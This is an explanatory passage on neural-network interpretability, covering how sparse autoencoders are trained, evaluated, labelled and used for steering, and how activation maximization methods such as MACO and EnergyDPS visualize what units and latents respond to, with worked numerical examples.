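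To collect training data for an SAE, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the layer's activations. A language model produces one vector per token at that layer. The network stays fixed, and the SAE receives neither the text nor any labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Training each SAE took 500 million tokens and about 12 hours on a single chip.

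Training an SAE requires choosing the width of the dictionary and how many latents can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents for every dimension of the layer, 73,728 in all, with between 80 and 320 active per token. Raising either number lowers the reconstruction error. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that low error can't be the only goal. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but this would explain nothing about the activations.

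Wide dictionaries also leave some latents unused. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning that they had not been active once in 10 million tokens. They reduced this share by starting each encoder row as a copy of the latent's dictionary direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the active ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

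### Three directions in a plane

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE can produce the wrong code. For example, a layer with two dimensions could represent three concepts, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length one and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. An SAE with exactly these directions as both its dictionary and the rows of W, and with no offsets, computes cᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · a).

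If a = 3d₁, the three dot products are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (3, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

If a = 3d₁ + 2d₂, the dot products are 3 − 1 = 2, −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and −1.5 − 1 = −2.5. The code is therefore (2, 0.5, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0). Both concepts appear in it, but the second has only a quarter of its original strength. The reconstruction error is d₁ + 1.5d₂, and its squared length is a quarter of the squared length of a.

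Choosing other encoder weights doesn't solve the problem. The first row of W must be perpendicular to d₂ to recover the 3 regardless of the amount of d₂. It must also be perpendicular to d₃ to recover the 3 when d₁ occurs with d₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

This problem comes from the encoder, which applies one fixed linear map to every input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists this limit as one reason two training runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes. Older dictionary learning methods search for the best code for each input separately, but they do not scale to the billions of tokens that SAEs need.

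### Four ways to keep a code sparse

The L1 penalty also tends to shrink activations below the values that would best rebuild a. Suppose a = 3d₁ and only latent 1 is active. The loss is (3 − c₁)² + λc₁, which is lowest at c₁ = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.6 the best activation is 2.7, although 3 would rebuild a exactly. Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for activations that reduced the error. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, these activations tended to be higher than the encoder's.

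Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty by using TopK, a design that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013. It keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the same test, its activations showed no bias in either direction. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error. But every token gets k latents, however much its activation contains.

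BatchTopK relaxes that rule by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applies to SAEs, gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same two tokens and three latents. The first row gives the values before any rule is applied. Token A's two small values in that row are interference.

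| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 0.3, 0.2) | (1.4, 1.5, 1.2) |
| ReLU after shrinkage of 0.3 | (2.7, 0, 0) | (1.1, 1.2, 0.9) |
| TopK, two per token | (3.0, 0.3, 0) | (1.4, 1.5, 0) |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | (3.0, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.5, 1.2) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | (3.0, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.5, 1.2) |

TopK keeps some interference for token A and drops a real component of token B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU avoid both errors here and give the same codes, because the two methods are closely related. Under BatchTopK, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch, which is undesirable after training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda therefore switch to a single fixed threshold once training ends, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation in each batch over a number of batches.

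JumpReLU is harder to train because its output jumps at the threshold, so the threshold can't be learned with the ordinary gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient instead. With JumpReLU, they can penalize the number of active latents directly, which doesn't shrink the activations, but that number is still hard to set in advance.

In Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's comparison, BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They also fed the reconstructed activations back into each model and measured how much its predictions worsened. Predictions worsened less with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU at every sparsity setting on GPT-2 Small, but on Gemma only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. The choice between the two depends on the model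 and on what the SAE is for.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary gives an SAE more ways to represent activations with few active latents, and some of them make the code harder to interpret. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They mostly used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each letter to predict directly from the layer's activations whether a word starts with it.

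The mildest effect is splitting, in which one latent of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In one of the SAEs, words starting with L had two latents, one for lower case and one for capitals. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to recognise. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues are more worried in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), because if latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a latent for punctuation, the dictionary has lost a concept that the network may use.

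Training for sparsity can also lead an SAE to merge independent concepts. An SAE can represent ten colours and ten shapes with 20 latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A wide SAE can instead use 100 latents, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". This is sparser because only one latent is active for each coloured shape.

Absorption can make a latent inactive on some inputs that have the feature it seems to represent. Latent 6510 in one Gemma Scope SAE is active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score as a classifier for these words is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that fall on S words) with recall (the share of S words that activate it). But latent 6510 is inactive on "short". Latent 1085 is active instead, and its direction has a component along the probe's direction for "starts with S". That component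 is about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested which latent the model used to spell "short". Setting latent 1085 to zero changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" played no part, even though the model could identify the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

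Training produces this result because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The word "short" has the activation p + q, and every other S word has p. With the dictionary {p, q}, "short" needs two latents at 1 each, so its penalty is 2λ. With the dictionary {p, (p + q)/√2}, it needs only the second latent, at √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every word's activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss.

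The second solution works only if the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". An encoder row of p − q does this, since it gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The latent's direction in the dictionary is still p, so inspecting the direction would not reveal that the latent stays off for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption in a toy layer with 50 dimensions and four concepts, whose directions were at right angles. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. Superposition played no part, because the layer had more dimensions than concepts. In real language models, the team found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

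The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss to preserve latents for general concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of these nested reconstructions. If the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" is not, switching off the "starts with S" latent on the word "short" makes the reconstruction from the first 2,048 worse.

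With 40 active latents per token, this design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. However, its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Nesting also doesn't prevent absorption between latents in the same group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next.

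Much of the evidence on absorption comes from tests that use the first letters of words, which are easy to check. *SAEBench* (2025), the most common test suite for SAEs, uses such tests, as does *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of concepts directly. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates, so they probably underestimate how common it is. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests families of related concepts and also counts cases where the main latents contribute too little.

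### What the dictionary leaves out

If an SAE explains 72% of the variance in a layer's activations, it leaves 28% unexplained. Some of that comes from the encoder, as in the plane example. Some comes from the dictionary, because the loss averages over tokens, so using a latent for a concept that almost never occurs does little to reduce it. And some of the activation may not consist of sparse directions. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fit much better if they assumed a minimum error that adding latents could not remove, and they suggest unstructured noise as one possible cause.

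How much an SAE's reconstruction error matters depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their largest SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted text. The reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the layer is set to zero, but zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a model of the same quality, which was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. The second figure better shows the risk of treating the code as a full description of the layer, because the error can contain something the network needs even when the list of active latents looks complete.

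### Finding, labelling and testing a latent

A result such as "the SAE found a latent for straps" involves three steps that can fail independently, though papers often report it as a single discovery. First, training finds a latent, which at this point has only an index number, a direction and a record of when it is active. Someone then labels it. Finally, an experiment on the network tests whether changing the latent has the effect that the label suggests.

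The simplest way to label a latent is to read the dataset examples on which it is most active. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers usually have language models do this. One model reads examples and writes a label, and a second model uses the label to predict whether the latent will be active on new ones (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). The score is the second model's success rate. When Chanin repeated the procedure five times on one SAE with different random seeds, the average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so chance has little effect on the score.

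A poor label can score well even when the score is repeatable. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well. The label had high recall but low precision. Testing it on phrases such as "the bus stop" would show the mistake. Absorption causes the reverse problem, because someone who reads only the top examples for latent 6510 won't notice that "short" is missing. Korznikov and colleagues also report that SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values score almost as well as fully trained ones.

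*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) takes labels from people instead. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a language model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They measured the predictions by F1 score, adjusted for how common each tag was so that scores for rare and common tags were comparable. The method doesn't need a language model to guess the labels, but it can only assign labels that people have already used as tags.

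Testing a latent means changing its activation while the network runs. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the procedure from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet:

1. Run the network up to the layer and record the activation a.
2. Encode and decode it, and store the reconstruction error, e = a − â.
3. Set the chosen latent's activation to a new value α and leave the rest of the code unchanged.
4. Decode the new code, add e, and run the remaining layers on the result.

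Because the decoder is linear, these steps replace a with a + (α − cᵢ)dᵢ. Setting α to zero ablates the latent, and steering usually sets α high. Without the error term, every edit would also delete whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and a change in the output might come from that deletion instead of the change to the latent.

Adding the error back can leave part of an ablated concept in the activation. In the plane example, the activation 3d₁ + 2d₂ had the code (2, 0.5, 0). Ablating latent 1 subtracts 2d₁ and leaves d₁ + 2d₂, so a third of the first concept remains in the error term. Yet encoding the edited activation again gives exactly zero for latent 1. An ablation that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

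A correct label doesn't ensure that steering will work either, because the label describes when the encoder activates the latent, whereas steering adds the decoder's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen call the encoder the detecting part and the decoder the generating part. Their main method keeps only latents that also pass a separate check of their influence on the output. They steer at every token and choose the best α for each latent from values between 100 and 575. Their latents still perform somewhat worse than plain prompting on a standard steering benchmark.

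### Transcoders explain a step of computation

An SAE shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer produced them. Transcoders address the second question. A transcoder also has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder, but it is trained to predict a component's output f(x) from its input x, whereas an SAE on that output is trained to reconstruct f(x) from f(x) itself. The component is usually a feed-forward block, the part of a language model's layer that processes each token separately.

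Suppose such a block in an image network adds a "dog" direction whenever the input contains both fur and straps. An SAE on the output might have a latent for "dog", but the SAE's code would not show what had activated that latent. A transcoder latent with the same output direction would have an encoder row that responds to fur and straps, so its weights link the block's input to its output. This makes transcoders useful for tracing computations through several layers.

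This larger claim can be wrong in more ways. A transcoder can predict a block's outputs well on its training data but compute them differently, just as a local surrogate can match a model's scores without using the same computation. The transcoder also introduces its own error, which researchers have to account for when they replace the original block with it.

### Images, proteins and molecules

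The loss has no term specific to language, and Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as widespread in vision and other fields. The unit of data and the way to label a latent differ between fields.

In an image network, each position in a layer can supply one activation vector, so researchers can map where in a photo a latent is active. In the terrier photo, the "straps" latent should be active over the harness. But several labels often fit the same photos. If most harnesses in the collection are red and worn by dogs, the photos that activate this latent fit "straps", "red fabric" and "a dog's chest". This is one reason vision researchers also synthesise images for latents.

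A protein language model processes a chain of amino acids much as an ordinary language model processes words, so an SAE gets one vector per amino acid. Few people can label a latent by looking at the sequences that activate it, but biologists can compare it with databases that mark binding sites and other known regions. A latent that matches no entry may represent something biologists have not yet described, or nothing of interest, and they can't tell which from the database.

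*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a BatchTopK SAE to a network that generates candidate drug molecules. The layer has 256 dimensions and the dictionary has 1,024 latents, with an average of 64 active per molecule. Relative to the size of the layer, this code is much less sparse than the language-model codes above. Korznikov and colleagues' sparsest setting had 80 active latents in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that latents become less interpretable when the number of active ones approaches the number of dimensions, though here it is only a quarter of that number.

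### Starting from a named concept

People can also find directions without an SAE by choosing a concept first. They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the activations, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is a simple example. A linear probe, like those for first letters, learns such a direction from many labelled examples.

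An SAE finds directions first, and their labels come later. A probe starts with a label, so nobody has to guess what its direction means, although the examples used to find it may differ in more than the intended concept. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Other unsupervised methods also leave naming until last, including CRAFT, which breaks an image network's activations into concepts.

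For a concept that somebody can already name, a probe is usually a better tool than an SAE. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, no Gemma Scope SAE had latents that matched the probes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the correct answers and the SAEs were not, but a user who has labelled examples will want to use those labels. A probe's direction still needs to be tested by intervention, just as a latent does.

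SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on sepia tones can collect sepia and ordinary photos and fit a direction to them. An SAE doesn't require that suspicion, because someone looking through its latents might come across one that is active on all the old-looking photos.

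## How activation maximization explains a unit

A latent that is active on all the old-looking photos in a collection might respond to sepia tones, film grain or stiff poses, and the photos alone may not show which. Activation maximization builds a new image that only has to contain what raises the latent's activation.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, state the method as an optimization problem. They keep the network's parameters fixed and look for

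x* = argmax aᵤ(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where aᵤ(x) is the activation of unit u, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and ρ is a chosen length. To find x*, they use gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of aᵤ with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
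5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

For example, suppose a unit reads two pixels with weights (3, 4), so aᵤ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the input's length can be at most 1. The activation equals the length of the weight vector, which is 5, times the length of the input, times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is highest when the input has length 1 and points the same way as the weights. That input is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5.

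The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step of ascent reaches (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29). The activation rises from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56 after another step, and eventually to 5. Without the limit on length, it would rise forever. The finished picture shows the weights, which can be used to calculate the unit's activation for any other input.

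A single non-linear step can break this link. The unit max(3x₁ + 4x₂, −4.9x₁) has the same best input and the same maximum of 5, but its activation for (−1, 0) is 4.9. The picture of its maximum doesn't show this, and in general a maximum doesn't determine how a unit responds elsewhere. Ascent that starts near (−1, 0) also stays there instead of reaching the better input.

Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts in small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. They also tested each pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

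### Why plain ascent produces noise

On deep image classifiers, the same procedure gives much worse pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that the image fills with high-frequency patterns, which change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and that tuning the step size doesn't remove them. The unit responds strongly to these images, but they don't resemble anything in a photo.

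The size of the input is part of the reason. If a photo has 150,528 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gradient for each is either 0.01 or -0.01, then shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 15, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. Few people would notice such a shift. Adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, exploit the same sensitivity.

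Olah and colleagues also point to layers that skip positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which gradient ascent copies into the image. They say nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

High-frequency patterns show something true about the network, because they do raise the unit's activation. But they may do so through a different path in the layers than photos do, so they are a poor guide to the unit's role in ordinary use. Most later work restricts the search to more natural-looking images, and each restriction adds an assumption that doesn't come from the network.

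### Penalties, transformations and generators

A penalty changes the goal to maximizing aᵤ(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. One common choice of R adds up the squares of the pixel values. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that natural images are mostly smooth. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has one. If R squares the differences, a gradual ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 adds a third as much to R as the sharp edge does, so the penalty also blurs real edges. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several new regularizers of this kind because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize.

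A penalty can add content to the image as well as remove it. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualizes SAE latents with a penalty on pixel values that favours dark backgrounds. This makes sense for images of cells, but it means that a dark background in the result is not evidence that the latent responds to darkness.

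With random transformations, the researcher shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive these changes keep growing. This usually removes fine noise. It also relies on the unit's preferred pattern surviving, which is a reasonable assumption for a unit that responds to fur but less so for one that responds to lines at one exact angle. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with both of the penalties above to visualize SAE latents.

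Olah and colleagues also change the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and ascent can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Suppose a wave's strength in the image is w times the coefficient that ascent adjusts. This scaling multiplies the gradient by w, then multiplies the resulting step by w again in the image, so the wave changes w² times as much as it would without the scaling. If w is 0.1 for fine waves, they grow a hundred times more slowly. The maxima stay the same, but ascent may reach a different one. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

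A learned image generator restricts the search much more strongly. The search adjusts the generator's input, and the generator turns it into an image that resembles its training photos. The results look the most realistic, but as Olah and colleagues note, it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* demonstrates this problem by guiding an image generator with both the activation of one SAE latent and a text prompt about a great white shark. As the weight on the prompt rose, the content of the images changed greatly, while the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. A high activation therefore doesn't show that the subject of the picture comes from the latent.

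Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the image unrestricted and replace the gradient. For a given input, a deep network acts like a linear model whose weights depend on that input, f(x) = W(x)x. The gradient combines these weights with how they change as the input changes. Their method, PullbackAscent, follows only the weights, which it computes after softening the on/off switching of the ReLUs. In ten steps from ordinary photos, it added recognizable necks, eyes and beaks for the class "ostrich", while gradient ascent produced mostly noise.

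The new direction doesn't always increase the activation, though. Take the function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of the ReLU, at x = −2. The current weight on x is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, so PullbackAscent would increase x. But the gradient is about −0.09, so a small increase in x lowers the output. PullbackAscent avoids assumptions about natural images, but it loses the guarantee that a small enough step raises the activation.

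### MACO's fixed magnitudes

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the Fourier method to every label score of a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency content in the resulting images than in real photos. They had not seen this problem in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations didn't fix it.

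Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude is the strength of the wave, and the phase determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over a large set of photos, such as ImageNet. Call the result r.
2. Combine r with a set of phases φ and turn the waves into an image, x = F⁻¹(re^{iφ}), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform.
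3. Crop the image at random, enlarge the crop, add a little noise and run the network on it.
4. Adjust φ along the gradient of the unit's activation, and return to step 2.

Fine patterns can't dominate the image, because changing the phases can't strengthen the fine waves. MACO also needs no penalty weight λ, and it uses only two transformations instead of ten or more. Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly by phase. This is a good reason to expect readable pictures, but it doesn't show that networks rely on phase too.

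One test compared MACO with the earlier Fourier method by giving six other classifiers pictures made for 500 labels. For pictures made with a ResNet, those classifiers chose the intended label 82–97% of the time with MACO and 20–64% with the Fourier method. For pictures made with a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%. Pictures score well on this test if they show patterns that many networks share, so a picture that revealed an odd shortcut learned by only one network would score badly.

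Making the pictures more realistic can also lower their label scores. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the average score rose from about 5 to 8, and when they also removed the noise, it rose to almost 12, but the pictures became less similar to real photos. They acknowledge that realistic pictures need not be good explanations, and that showing a network's reliance on a spurious pattern may require an image with unnatural magnitudes.

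### Sampling instead of maximizing

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* changes the problem itself. Instead of one best image, it looks for a whole distribution of images that activate the unit strongly but otherwise resemble natural ones. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit or latent. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, the KL-minimal principle picks the one with the smallest

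KL(q‖p) = average of log[q(x)/p(x)] over images drawn from q.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β rises with the required activation m. The formula makes each natural image more likely the more it activates the unit.

Suppose 1% of natural images are close-ups of tennis balls, which give the unit an activation of 4, and 9% show tennis courts, which give it an activation of 2. All other images give an activation of 0. With β = 1, balls make up about 26% of q and courts 32%. With β = 2, balls make up 84% and courts 14%. Pure maximization is the limit as β grows, and it shows only balls, so a reader wouldn't learn that courts also activate the unit.

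Selecting real images above an activation threshold has a different problem. Moving the threshold from just below 2 to just above it changes the selection from 90% courts and 10% balls to all balls. The paper proves that q is always at least as close to the natural distribution as such a selection with the same average activation.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the paper substitutes a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image. The paper's sampling method, EnergyDPS, runs the network on that prediction, computes the gradient of the latent's activation with respect to the current noisy image, and moves the image slightly in that direction as well as denoising it. This needs no further training, but it only approximates q because the exact correction depends on probabilities that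 are generally impossible to compute.

The paper compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 latents of a transcoder trained on the vision model DINOv3, using settings that gave all methods similar activations. DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes a text-to-image generator produce images that activate the latent.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP score | NRQM score | Seconds per image |
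|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 96 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM both estimate image quality, with higher scores for better images. EnergyDPS scores clearly higher than the other methods on QualiCLIP and about the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM. Neither score measures whether the picture explains the latent, and a generator trained on photos has an obvious advantage on both. Four human raters who didn't know which method had produced which images also found a shared concept easier to see in those from EnergyDPS, but their judgments don't show whether the images explain the latent correctly either. The comparison with MACO is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix describes its MACO baseline as optimizing pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues' method optimizes phases.

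EnergyDPS's explanations still depend on its generator. Replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces lowered the QualiCLIP score from 0.58 to 0.48. The paper acknowledges this dependence and that the explanations may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. EnergyDPS is therefore good for seeing how a latent behaves on ordinary photos, but poor for finding responses to patterns that photos rarely contain.

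### How the target changes the claim

All of these methods need a number to maximize, and different numbers support different claims about the network:

| Target | Number to maximize | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation at one position | A pattern that activates the neuron at that position |
| Channel | Sum of its activations over all positions | A pattern that activates the channel anywhere, often repeated |
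| Class score | The label's score before conversion to a probability | Evidence for the label |
| Class probability | The label's share after conversion | Evidence for the label and against the others |
| Direction | Similarity between the layer's activations and a chosen vector | An input that the layer represents along that vector |
| SAE latent | The latent's activation in the code | An input that the encoder detects |

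*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to image classifiers. Maximizing a label's score can produce a different picture from maximizing its probability. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "dog" and "teapot", each with a score of 2 and so a probability of 50%. Raising the "dog" score to 4 increases its probability to 88%, but so does lowering the "teapot" score to 0. An image with a high "dog" probability may therefore just be very unlike a teapot. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximizing scores, although they suggest that probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

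For a direction v, the result depends on the similarity measure. If v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 3) has a larger dot product with v than (2, 0) does, 3 against 2, but half of (3, 3) is unrelated to v. The cosine ignores length and is higher for (2, 0), 1 against 0.71. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes the cosine for concept directions such as "pool table" and "horse", and gets largely consistent pictures for directions found in two different ways. A readable picture is still weak evidence that a direction is special, because Olah and colleagues found that random directions also often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

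A target can also combine several units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) selects the neurons that contribute to a prediction and uses MACO to maximize the sum of their activations. One extremely active neuron can make this sum high, so the picture need not show something that activates all of them.

For an SAE latent, gradients pass from the encoder back through the network to the image. The result shows what activates the latent, which can differ from the effect of steering along its dictionary direction. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, the language model GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 latents and 100 neurons on a scale from 1 to 4. It scored 74% of the latents above 2.5, compared with 28% of the neurons. This fits the idea that many neurons are polysemantic, although the test was small and GPT-5.4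 was the only rater.

In a network that generates images over many steps, the same latent can also give different pictures at different steps. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a latent in a diffusion model whose pictures showed a human figure at two of the three steps tested and nothing recognizable at the third.

### Units with several preferred inputs

The non-linear unit from earlier, max(3x₁ + 4x₂, −4.9x₁), has two preferred inputs, and a single picture can show only one. A diversity objective optimizes several pictures together and rewards differences between them. For two pictures x and y, it could maximize

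aᵤ(x) + aᵤ(y) − μ · cos(x, y),

where μ sets the importance of diversity. With μ = 0.5, two copies of (0.6, 0.8) score 5 + 5 − 0.5 = 9.5. One copy of (0.6, 0.8) and one of (−1, 0) score 5 + 4.9 + 0.3 = 10.2, because their cosine is −0.6. The pair therefore reveals both preferences.

Olah and colleagues compare pictures by which channels are active together, regardless of position, because a direct pixel comparison would count moving a dog to the left as a large difference. For one unit, ordinary ascent had produced eyes and curved edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity objective, some pictures had no eyes, and fur texture seemed the better explanation. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

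A large diversity weight μ makes the pictures differ more but moves them away from what most activates the unit. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details, such as eyes, appear for this reason. They also found a unit whose pictures included cats, foxes and cars. The objective can reveal such a mixture but doesn't show whether the network treats it as one concept.

Other methods use real images to produce varied pictures. One, which Olah and colleagues credit to Wei and colleagues, groups the training images by their activations and makes a picture for each group. Another starts the ascent from different dataset examples.

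Dataset examples can also replace synthetic pictures. They are realistic, and people can inspect images that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most. Inspecting both is useful because the content of the images can change with the level of activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a latent whose images showed court-like surfaces at lower activations and tennis balls at higher ones.

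But dataset examples can't show a pattern that the dataset lacks, and they contain much that has no effect on the unit. Erhan and colleagues noted that it is hard to tell which part of an example caused the activation, or how many examples to keep. If every strongly activating photo shows a dog on grass, a synthetic picture of fur alone would show that the unit can activate without the grass. Finding the examples can also be slow. In the same tests of EnergyDPS, searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds per latent, although a single pass could record the best examples for many latents.

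### Vision transformers and text

Convolutional networks suit activation maximization because a channel applies the same detector at every position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) treated a given entry of these vectors as a channel and combined its values over all patches. They used a Fourier-based method to compare a transformer with three convolutional networks.

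All four networks gave red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly". The convolutional networks produced clearer, more local shapes, such as MobileNet's many small ladybugs side by side. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which lets a transformer combine information from distant patches. But Fel and colleagues found that Fourier-based ascent adds too much fine detail on transformers, so some of the difference may come from the visualization method. Repeating the comparison with MACO would help separate the two explanations.

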